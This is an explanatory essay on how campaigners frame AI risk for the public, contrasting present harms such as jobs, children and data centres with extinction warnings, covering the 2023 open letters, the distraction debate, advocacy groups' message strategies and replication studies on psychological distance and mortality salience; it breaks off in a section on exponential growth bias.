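# Present harms or future catastrophe: how advocates frame AI risk for the public, and what each framing does

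## The two framings and the dispute between them

People who want limits on artificial intelligence (AI) must choose which of its dangers to talk about first. Some lead with harms that listeners can already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs, biased decisions, chatbots that hurt children, or data centres that raise electricity bills. Others lead with catastrophe, meaning AI that kills people on a vast scale, permanently escapes human control, or ends the human species. Since 2023 this choice has divided people who agree that governments do too little about AI. Critics of the extinction warnings say these draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. More recently, some of those who fear extinction have complained that campaigns about bills, jobs and children will win laws that don't address the gravest danger.

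### Framing, salience, mobilisation, existential risk

Framing means choosing which aspect of a problem to put first, and so what the audience takes the problem to be. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* gives the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing as picking out certain parts of a situation and making them "more salient" to an audience, so as to promote a particular account of the problem, its cause and its remedy. For example, two campaigners may agree on every fact about a new AI model and still frame it differently. One uses a present-harm framing and leads with the illustrators the model will put out of work. This presents a labour problem, with employers to blame and bargaining rights as a natural remedy. The other uses a catastrophe framing and leads with the chance that the model's successors will escape human control, which is a safety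 problem for which the remedy might be compulsory testing or a halt.

In opinion research, salience has a narrower sense than Entman's. It means how high an issue ranks among the problems people have in mind, as distinct from whether they agree it is a problem. Polls on AI suggest a wide gap between the two. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said they believed AI threatens humanity's future. Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two polls asked different questions, and their results are compatible because a person can agree that AI might end humanity without thinking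 about it when voting.

Mobilisation means moving people from concern to action, such as signing a petition, contacting a representative or voting on the issue. A tech founder new to AI safety compared two examples in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning about extinction from AI, brought about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison favours the petition, since a signature takes a minute and a march takes a day, and the petitioners had one particular building to stop. But local opponents have blocked or delayed dozens of AI infrastructure projects in the United States, according to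 Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk, which *Existential Risks* defines as an outcome that would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition excludes terrible events from which humanity could recover, and Bostrom's examples of these include a world war fought with conventional weapons. An AI system that killed everyone would meet the definition, as would one that took permanent control and left people alive but powerless. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen that killed fifty million people, that would not meet it, though a campaigner who led with this scenario would still be using a catastrophe framing.

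Few people keep to these distinctions in public. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that writers on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" more or less interchangeably, usually with extinction in mind. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), then Bostrom's research group at Oxford, advised that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better term, because everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon.

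### Why "near-term versus long-term" misleads

Many writers describe the dispute as one between near-term and long-term risks. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) showed that researchers were using this distinction for at least four separate choices: whether to study today's systems or much more advanced ones, whether to study immediate or distant effects, whether to stay with well-understood problems or take on speculative ones, and whether to consider harms of every size or only the largest. Sometimes a single author defined "near-term" by date and "long-term" by the power of the technology.

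The muddle caused problems. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon, but Bostrom's argument never relied on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the talk of dates hid the two men's actual disagreement, which was about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in advance. The label also leaves no place for a present-day system with very long-term consequences, such as a biased algorithm that entrenches inequality for generations.

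Public messages about AI harm are best compared by when they say the harm will come, how severe and how certain it is, and who will suffer it. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine these questions by assuming that harms expected soon are modest, well understood and limited to particular groups, and that harms to everyone are speculative and distant. This assumption is weakest on timing, because some people think AI could cause catastrophe soon. In May 2023, more than three years before the extinction warnings of September 2026, the journalist Kevin Roose reported that some people believed AI could disrupt whole societies within a few years. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, noted that a fast-growing number of research leaders thought artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) was feasible within decades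 "or even years". In a 2023 article quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expects everyone on Earth to die shortly after somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions. Anyone who agrees with him and thinks such an AI is a few years away sees extinction as a near-term problem.

The table places four messages on these dimensions. The messages about data centres, children and jobs summarise themes from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, and the extinction message summarises themes from Yudkowsky.

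| Message | When | How severe | How certain | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This data centre will raise your bills and drain your water." | Once it opens | Costly, rarely dangerous | Familiar in kind; the amount varies by site | Households nearby |
| "AI companions are hurting our children." | Now | From unhealthy attachment to, in some lawsuits, death | Heavy use is well documented; cause is harder to prove | Teenagers and their families |
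| "AI will take your job." | Now for some, over the coming years for others | Grave for a household, survivable for a society | Forecasts conflict | Workers, with junior staff among the earliest |
| "If anyone builds a too-powerful AI, everyone dies." | Soon after someone builds it, possibly within years | Total and irreversible | No precedent; experts disagree widely | Everyone |

The extinction message differs from the others in severity and certainty. It may not differ in timing at all, and the warning about jobs is also partly a forecast. Sorting messages by the harm they lead with is therefore safer than sorting them by when that harm is supposed to happen.

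### The letters of 2023

The dispute began before the documents that made it famous. In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars said that the dominant stories about AI, whether of machine takeover or of miracle cures for social problems, distracted the public from what the technology could actually do. Prunkl and Whittlestone described two hostile camps, also in 2020. The dispute remained among academics until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

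In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. They mixed the two framings in making their case, starting with present harms and ending with catastrophe. They asked whether society should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace people, and risk losing control of civilisation.

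Critics took the letter to be mainly about catastrophe. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse, and objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was overstated, because the signatories had asked about propaganda and called for watermarks on synthetic media, which Gebru and colleagues also endorsed. But the criticism was fair on exploited workers and stolen data.

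The Center for AI Safety followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement used only the catastrophe framing and mentioned no harm that AI had already caused, although the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in the accompanying press release.

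Replies came within a day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan distinguished important problems from urgent ones. They argued that if the signatories believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments.

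In June, the *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" called narratives of existential risk "fearmongering" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine served technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". It also objected that these narratives let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

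Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the most combative version of the case that August, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wanted regulators to look at wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their workers. They wrote that corporate laboratories publish reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Hanna and Bender argued both that talk of extinction draws attention away from real victims and that the danger is a fantasy, because language models cannot reason. The second argument has become weaker as the models have improved, but the first does not depend on it, because one real danger can distract from another.

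### What the distraction claim asserts

The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to its present harms. Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt it as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk leads to more hype and investment, to technology executives dominating policy debate while arguing for self-regulation, to companies steering public discussion toward the future, and to politicians writing proposals for AI that does not yet exist. The second is that these effects, where they occur, distract from real harms today.

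All four effects concern investors, companies and lawmakers. Another form of the claim concerns the public, and holds that people who hear about extinction come to care less about bias or deepfakes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) calls this the "distraction hypothesis" and tests it with survey experiments. One form could be true even if the other is false. For example, voters might go on worrying about deepfakes while their government devoted its only AI bill of the decade to models that nobody had built.

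### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a first version of the argument, circulated within weeks, and *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) developed it. The reasoning resembles an expected-loss calculation, which multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. If one harm is a million times larger than another, it deserves equal concern at a millionth of the probability.

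Price used commercial aviation to illustrate how low the acceptable risk should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and an assumed three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one accident in 10 million flights. Price offered that as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill everybody. The median respondent in a survey of machine-learning researchers, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, gave a 5 percent probability to outcomes such as human extinction from human-level AI. That is half a million times Price's limit. The two numbers are not quite comparable, since people take millions of flights and can go extinct only once, and the 5 percent is a guess. But the guess would have to be too high by a factor of hundreds of thousands for the risk to fall below Price's limit.

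Price therefore argued that the two sides carry unequal burdens of proof. Someone who wants the danger taken seriously need only show that it is not negligible, while someone who wants to dismiss it needs near certainty, which *Nature*'s editors could not have had. Price considered two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for such an event. Price replied that risk managers routinely use experts' rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The second, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can forbid anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepted that this worry is reasonable in general but denied that it applies here, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

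This is a strong answer to the demand to stop talking about extinction, but a weaker answer to the claim that such talk distracts from present harms. A critic can grant that a small chance of extinction deserves attention and still hold that the attention comes at the expense of people already jailed because of an algorithm. The principle also doesn't settle which danger a campaigner should mention first. Price acknowledged that time and money are finite and recommended that one community deal with both kinds of risk. Others sought the same compromise. In August 2023, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. In October, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published an open letter asking for American laws against both present harms and emerging threats.

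The dispute continued after the compromise. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that AI companies point to grand dangers to distract people from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

### The opposite worry

By then present harms had a mass following, and some people who feared extinction had begun to worry about being crowded out themselves. The commentator Anton Leicht, whose view Transformer reported in the spring of 2026, opposes building a popular movement for AI safety. He expects that a movement which takes up everyone's grievances will end up dropping the one that should be central. Popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centres or a child-safety bill, do not necessarily make good policy, and a clumsy campaign could squander the movement's best asset, the credibility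 of its experts. For example, a county that turns away a data-centre developer protects its own water and power supply, but the developer can train the same model somewhere else. Masley, who writes about AI and the environment, also doubts that the data-centre backlash will do much for safety on its own, though it may lead more people to think seriously about AI.

People can share this worry without fearing extinction. The Guardian's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) supports the local campaigns but warns that focusing on data centres obscures a larger problem, the political and financial power that AI companies are accumulating. That harm is both present and enormous, which is another reason to distrust the division of AI risks into near-term and long-term.

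Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First gave Transformer the campaigner's answer to Leicht. McCoy argued that Congress will legislate on AI regardless and that the constituencies that organise will shape the law, so people who stay out of mass politics will find their concerns left out of it. Existential risk is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns and may need allies to be considered at all. It is less clear whether those allies want it. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that some of the AI industry's opponents regard the extinction warnings as part of the industry's own hype.

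## How campaigners choose what to say first

Some campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe say so in their first sentence. Others start with jobs or children because they expect more people to act on those subjects, and they hope to use the resulting pressure to address the larger danger. Senator Bernie Sanders and a growing coalition raise both present harms and catastrophe in the same speech. All of them work alongside unions, parents and local residents who oppose present harms for their own sake.

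### Stating the worst case

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI (2024) gave three reasons for saying this bluntly. First, hardly anyone else speaks candidly, because many organisations already take a pragmatic, coalition-building approach, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but water the message down in public. Second, audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them. Third, and most important to MIRI, its demands are so drastic that only the full message could motivate anyone to meet them. Unless legislators understand that a law is meant to keep humanity alive, MIRI expects them to compromise on it until it no longer can.

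MIRI accepts that, in the short term, some people will dismiss it or stop inviting it. Its main audience is policymakers and their advisers, though it also wants to reach voters, because elected officials try to please them. It leaves protests to others. MIRI bases its case for bluntness on what a strong enough law would require, and it had little data on how listeners respond. In 2024 it found the effect of its op-eds and interviews hard to measure, and at the end of 2025 it still needed someone to assess which arguments were working (MIRI, 2025).

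PauseAI has a rule against "tactical self-censorship". Its *Communication Strategy* says that some governance organisations hide how worried they are because they fear losing credibility, and that if everyone did the same, nobody would be left to tell the truth. But PauseAI also tells volunteers to stress uncertainty and not to say that AI will take over, whereas MIRI is sure that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone. PauseAI asks volunteers to acknowledge deepfakes, job loss and surveillance as harms that more powerful AI will make worse, and it courts unions because their members' jobs are at risk.

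ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies in Britain, Canada and the United States, is the strictest of the three. It wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, its leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that a ban requires widespread and specific awareness of extinction risk. Awareness must be widespread because a ban means giving up economic and military advantages, which governments will do only under pressure from many directions. The prospect of losing those advantages will also tempt everyone involved to settle for half-measures, so awareness must be specific too. Someone who believes that superintelligence would kill their family has a reason to reject half-measures that someone who vaguely dislikes AI lacks.

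ControlAI therefore dropped an earlier campaign against deepfakes, and since the end of 2024 it has campaigned only on extinction. It counts a lawmaker's public statement as a success only if the statement covers extinction or superintelligence, and it counts staff time spent promoting the issue of job loss as a failure. Miotti and colleagues cite the environmental movement as a warning. In their view, it welcomed anyone with warm feelings about the environment, became hugely prominent, and ended up opposing nuclear power and other measures that would have helped the climate.

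They also expect less resistance than most political campaigns meet, since almost nobody wants to die. This seems too hopeful, because people can agree that extinction would be terrible and still disagree about how likely it is. Companies and governments also have a motive to fight a ban, since they would lose economic and military advantages. The three estimate, mostly by gut feeling, that a budget of $50 million a year would give them about a 10 percent chance of success.

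In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour argues that fellow campaigners have misjudged which steps are hard. He thinks persuading lawmakers is the easiest step, and that the hard parts are getting their attention and finding something for them to do. Advisers had warned ControlAI that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction and suggested "current issues" instead. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI met had never had the danger explained to them. Within sixteen months, 125 British politicians had signed its statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, written by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI. One reader replied to Alfour that attention may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but that legislators must change their minds before they pass a law that costs companies a lot of money.

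### Starting with what people already worry about

The fullest case for leading with present harms is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It starts from the observation that most people favour regulating AI but rank it low among the country's problems. When the public ranks an issue low, lobbyists and officials decide what happens, and in the United States they currently favour faster development. Campaigners therefore need the public to make demands, which three years of prominent extinction warnings have not achieved. When Seismic tested messages on 1,063 Americans, jobs was the strongest theme and existential risk the weakest.

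Which present harm to emphasize depends on the audience. Trippenbach and colleagues identified two groups across five countries as especially likely to act. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people, use AI eagerly but fear for their white-collar jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million, feel more secure in their jobs but worry about future generations. Support for stricter rules is highest among World Guardians.

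The plan then depends on spillover, meaning that rules prompted by present harms also help to prevent catastrophic ones. Suppose a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, and horrified parents demand that their government act. Legislators could respond with safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. An agency that can test how a chatbot affects children has some of the staff and legal powers it would need to test whether a model could help build a weapon. But legislators could also respond with an age limit, which would do nothing about dangerous models. Trippenbach and colleagues consider spillover plausible but not automatic, and say that campaigners must keep presenting each harm as evidence that the whole system needs governing. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*,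 a summary of the same paper, omits this condition and concludes that the strategy creates the conditions for successful regulation.

Like ControlAI, Trippenbach and colleagues use environmentalism as their example, but they draw the opposite lesson. They point out that worries about air quality, wildlife and energy security combined into one lasting political agenda. Both sides agree that environmentalism won public attention, but they disagree about whether such a broad movement can turn that attention into the right laws.

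The tech founder who compared PauseAI's London march with the Pennsylvania petition proposes that the public make the issue impossible for politicians to ignore, and that experts turn the pressure into rules that work. The founder hopes that parents who start by worrying about AI companions will go on to ask why developers cannot make any such system reliably safe. Even if they never do, children will have safer products, so a campaign that fails to reduce the risk of catastrophe may still do some good.

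### Campaigns with no further aim

Many people care about a present harm for its own sake, not as a first step toward something else. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wants Congress to protect children from AI and social media. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Garcia rejected the idea of accepting a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, pointed to an agreement in which Microsoft promised teachers' unions not to train AI on students' data. Hollywood writers and actors struck in 2023 partly to stop studios from replacing them with AI-generated scripts and digital copies.

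These campaigners judge success differently. If Congress passed an age limit for chatbots and nothing else, many bereaved parents would have won much of what they asked for, while Trippenbach and colleagues would say that the campaign had stopped at a shallow fix. Weingarten's agreement with Microsoft was never meant to keep AI under human control, and it does nothing toward that. A campaigner who uses such people to reach another goal has to expect them to stop campaigning once they have what they wanted.

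### Putting both in one message

Some campaigners want to combine the two framings so that people who arrive through one concern stay for the other. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a writer from Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, complains that resistance to AI has been scattered. Writers strike, Google employees walk out over military contracts, and activists win city bans on facial recognition, but these efforts have not formed a movement. The article's remedy is a single story that connects the strikes, the walkouts, the people wrongly arrested because of biased software, and the insiders who warn of human extinction.

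The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has since tried to build that coalition. In March 2026 faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations issued a joint "Pro-Human AI Declaration", which the institute announced in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The declaration calls for protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. These principles are broad enough to cover both workers replaced by AI and humanity losing control of it. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely American voters supported human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. The pollsters asked people to choose between opposing statements, so the result shows what they agreed with, not how much the issue mattered to them.

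On 15 September 2026 the institute brought several hundred people to a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The programme included Garcia, Weingarten and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety fears. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), Sanders told the audience that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and make it harder for young people to find work. He also asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill with the same two aims.

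The speech shows how a joint message can work. A voter who calls Congress to support the bill may be thinking only about a daughter who can't find her first job, but the call still adds to the pressure for a ban on superintelligence. Much depends on what campaigners ask people to do, whichever harm they mention first. If Sanders had given the same warning about jobs but asked only for longer unemployment benefits, none of the resulting pressure would have been for a ban on superintelligence.

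Members of a broad coalition also have to tolerate disagreements. Steve Bannon, a former strategist in Trump's White House, spoke after Sanders and shared the senator's anger at technology "oligarchs". But Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Bannon also thought Congress was too slow and called for executive action.

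### A simple model of the choice

Campaigners on all sides make assumptions about the same three quantities, and multiplying these gives a rough value for a message:

value = people reached × share who act × share of the resulting pressure that bears on the campaigner's goal

The second quantity measures mobilisation. It is the number of people who apply pressure that makes the outcome the campaigner wants more likely.

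In an example with invented numbers, a campaigner who wants to prevent catastrophe can reach a million people with one message. A message about jobs would move 5 percent of them, or 50,000 people, to act, but most would ask for retraining schemes or limits on layoffs. Only a tenth of their pressure would bear on catastrophic risk, which is equivalent to 5,000 people pressing on that risk alone. A message about extinction would move just 1 percent, or 10,000 people, but 60 percent of their pressure would bear on catastrophic risk, which is equivalent to 6,000 people. The extinction message would therefore put more pressure on the campaigner's goal, even though it would move a fifth as many people.

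The extinction message is only narrowly ahead. The jobs message would overtake it if more than 12 percent of the pressure it creates concerned catastrophic risk, since 12 percent of 50,000 is 6,000, the extinction message's total. It would also overtake it if the extinction message moved 0.8 percent of its audience instead of 1 percent. More generally, leading with jobs is better when the jobs message moves more people by a larger factor than it loses in relevance. In the example, it moves five times as many people, but each person's pressure is a sixth as relevant.

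The table adds a joint message and a second campaigner, whose goal is to protect jobs. Its numbers are all invented too.

| Message to a million people | People who act | Share bearing on catastrophe | Value for preventing catastrophe | Share bearing on jobs | Value for protecting jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 | 80% | 40,000 |
| Extinction | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 5% | 500 |
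| Both | 30,000 | 25% | 7,500 | 60% | 18,000 |

With these numbers, the joint message is the best choice for the campaigner who fears catastrophe. It moves fewer people than the jobs message, but it is still the better choice as long as more than a fifth of their pressure serves the campaigner's goal. The campaigner for jobs has no reason to combine the two messages and would lose more than half of the useful pressure by doing so. This may be why a union leader can happily share a stage with people who fear extinction and still talk only about work.

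### Finding real numbers

Nobody knows the true values, and even a campaign that counts everything can't easily determine them. Miotti and colleagues report that about 2 percent of ControlAI's subscribers act when it emails them a request, and that 30,000 of its 180,000 subscribers (about 17 percent) have contacted a lawmaker at some point. But subscribers have already shown an interest, and the campaign's wider audience is much larger. Its advertisements and posts have appeared on American screens about 200 million times. If each viewer saw them ten times, they reached 20 million people, and those 30,000 would then be 0.15 percent of the audience, or slightly less because some of them live outside the United States. The share who acted therefore differs about a hundredfold depending on whether one counts subscribers or all viewers.

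Message tests help estimate the second quantity, the share who act. The most useful ones offer people a real petition to sign, because many who say they would act never do. A ranking such as Seismic's can show that jobs rank above extinction, but not whether five times as many people would act or only slightly more. Reach matters just as much, and it can change suddenly. Coxon and other insiders took the extinction message to a mass audience in September 2026 without an advertising budget, so comparing polls from before and after that month is one way to test what wide reach achieves.

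The third quantity is the hardest to measure, and campaigners disagree about it most. ControlAI expects it to be close to zero for a message about jobs, because people who don't understand the danger will accept half-measures. Trippenbach and colleagues expect it to be much higher if campaigners ask for the right laws. The evidence is what legislators do after a public outcry. If they respond to a child's death by requiring tests and audits of the most powerful models, Trippenbach and colleagues are right about spillover, but if they require only parental controls, ControlAI's suspicion looks justified.

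### What the model leaves out

A message can also move people to oppose its sender, and the formula does not subtract them. If a message brings 6,000 people to a campaigner's side and 7,000 to the other, it leaves the campaigner worse off than saying nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that even a campaign about present harms could provoke the industry to organise against it and dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic.

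A campaigner's message can also damage the trust that later messages depend on. Someone who joins a campaign about jobs and later discovers that its organisers care mainly about extinction may feel deceived, and may not listen when the organisers talk about extinction.

The formula also doesn't count the allies that a message attracts or drives away. In a hostile account, *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), the far-left World Socialist Web Site claimed that Sanders and the union leaders gave political legitimacy to fascists by appearing with Bannon. The same event launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations, which aims to influence state legislatures in January 2027. A test of messages can't show whether the alliance gained more supporters than it lost, because that depends on the messengers.

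Finally, the formula leaves out what other campaigners are saying. MIRI and PauseAI defend their candour partly by arguing that so many others have chosen to be discreet. A tenth organisation talking about jobs will add little, while the first to speak plainly about extinction may reach people who have never heard the argument. On this reasoning, the best message for one organisation could be a poor one for the movement, so campaigners need to know what others are saying before choosing their own message.

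## Why a distant or extreme threat may fail to move people

Trippenbach and colleagues expect extinction messages to fail for psychological as well as political reasons. They think people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. Many climate campaigners would add that people neglect threats that seem far away. If they are all right, even a well-worded extinction message will move few people. But psychologists have recently repeated many of the experiments behind these ideas with much larger samples, and some of the effects have almost disappeared.

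### Psychological distance

A threat is psychologically distant if it seems far off in time or place, improbable, or likely to affect other people rather than oneself. Construal level theory holds that people think about distant things in abstract terms and about near things in concrete ones. It predicts that people will treat "AI may one day end humanity" as an abstract idea but will picture a particular boy when they hear "a chatbot encouraged a boy at your son's school to hurt himself."

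An experiment from 1998 found that people thought more abstractly about the distant future than about the near future, with an effect of 0.92 standard deviations (0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large). Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated it with 2,941 people and found an effect of 0.08 (*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, 2026). They also repeated a study of distance in space, where the effect fell from 0.55 to 0.04. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies, each with two and a half times as many participants as the original, and that 19 failed to replicate.

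Campaigners care more about whether distance stops people from acting than about whether it makes them think abstractly. Climate researchers have studied this for years, because many assumed that the public saw global warming as a problem for polar bears and future generations. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) found little support for that assumption. It draws on 27 opinion polls from around the world and 30 experiments, according to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). Most people in the polls already thought climate change was happening now and nearby. Those who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and in some studies people who thought of victims far away were keener on action. The experiments gave very little evidence that making climate change feel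 closer leads people to do more.

Nearness may still change how people decide. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* describes two experiments in which participants who focused on nearby effects relied more on fear when judging climate policy, while those who focused on distant effects relied more on their scepticism.

The climate results apply only partly to AI, because many people do place extinction from AI in the future. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a 2023 study by the research group Rethink Priorities, asked Americans to explain their view of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning. Of the 31 percent who disagreed, 36 percent said other problems mattered more, many of them naming climate change or war, and 21.6 percent said AI was not a threat yet. One person concluded that the danger was not close because Siri could not reliably take dictation.

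Many of these respondents assumed that a danger which does not exist yet needs no attention now. A campaigner could answer them by explaining why preparations have to start early, without claiming that catastrophe is imminent. AI has become far more capable since 2023, so fewer people may now find the "not yet" objection convincing.

### Thoughts of death

According to terror management theory, people hold on to their culture's values to cope with knowing they will die, because those values give them a sense of purpose beyond survival. The theory's best-known prediction, the mortality salience hypothesis, is that reminding people of death makes them defend those values more strongly. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and trigger their defences, and that people will then dismiss it. They suggest that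 much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message.

The hypothesis has held up poorly over the past decade. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff report that 21 American laboratories repeated a classic 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 participants. Some participants reflected on their own death and others on something harmless, such as watching television. They then judged two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. In the original study, thinking about death made Americans favour the patriotic writer more. About half of the new laboratories followed a procedure developed with the original researchers, in case the effect depended on specialist know-how, and the others designed their own. Neither group reproduced the original result. The overall effect size was 0.07, with a margin of error that included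 zero.

Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who defend the theory, objected that the plan the team had registered in advance called for at least 40 people in each condition. When they dropped the laboratories that fell short, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then tried 45 ways of selecting the data, including the critics' own, and most produced evidence against the effect. An objection to the study's timing is harder to settle. The laboratories collected data in the months around the 2016 presidential election, and at least one of the original researchers had said they would not run a study of American patriotism at such a time.

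Other teams have also had trouble replicating the effect. The largest of three studies in *Defending one's worldviews under mortality salience* had 1,356 participants and found no significant effect, and Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) reported a set of failed replications in *Not so terrifying after all?*. In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) pooled the results of more than 600 experiments in a meta-analysis. They concluded that some effects are real but that many of the published ones may be spurious. They advised researchers to expect a correlation of 0.18 (a *d* of about 0.37), roughly half of what an earlier meta-analysis had found. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) described the same meta-analysis as a possible "nail in the coffin" for the theory.

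People can be made to think of death. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) asked students in 11 countries to write about either dying or dental pain, then complete word fragments such as "COFF_ _", which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about dying produced slightly more death-related words, an extra 0.17 out of a possible six. They produced the most when they did the word task immediately after writing. This counts against the theory's claim that people first push thoughts of death out of their minds, the part of the theory that matters most for an extinction warning.

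Even a large mortality salience effect would be weak evidence about AI messages, because judging essays about America is very different from judging a warning. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. In that study, 97 Americans read articles about severe, large-scale dangers from AI, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. The articles substantially changed the readers' views of AI. However, the researchers paid participants to read and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test. Someone who comes across the same articles on a phone can scroll past them, so people may still avoid extinction messages in everyday life.

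### Exponential growth

Something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times its original size after ten years. Someone who extends the first year's growth in a straight line will expect it to be only 11 times as large. Psychologists call this kind of mistake exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975, and Schonger and Sele found in 2021 that even highly educated people who know about the bias are prone to it.

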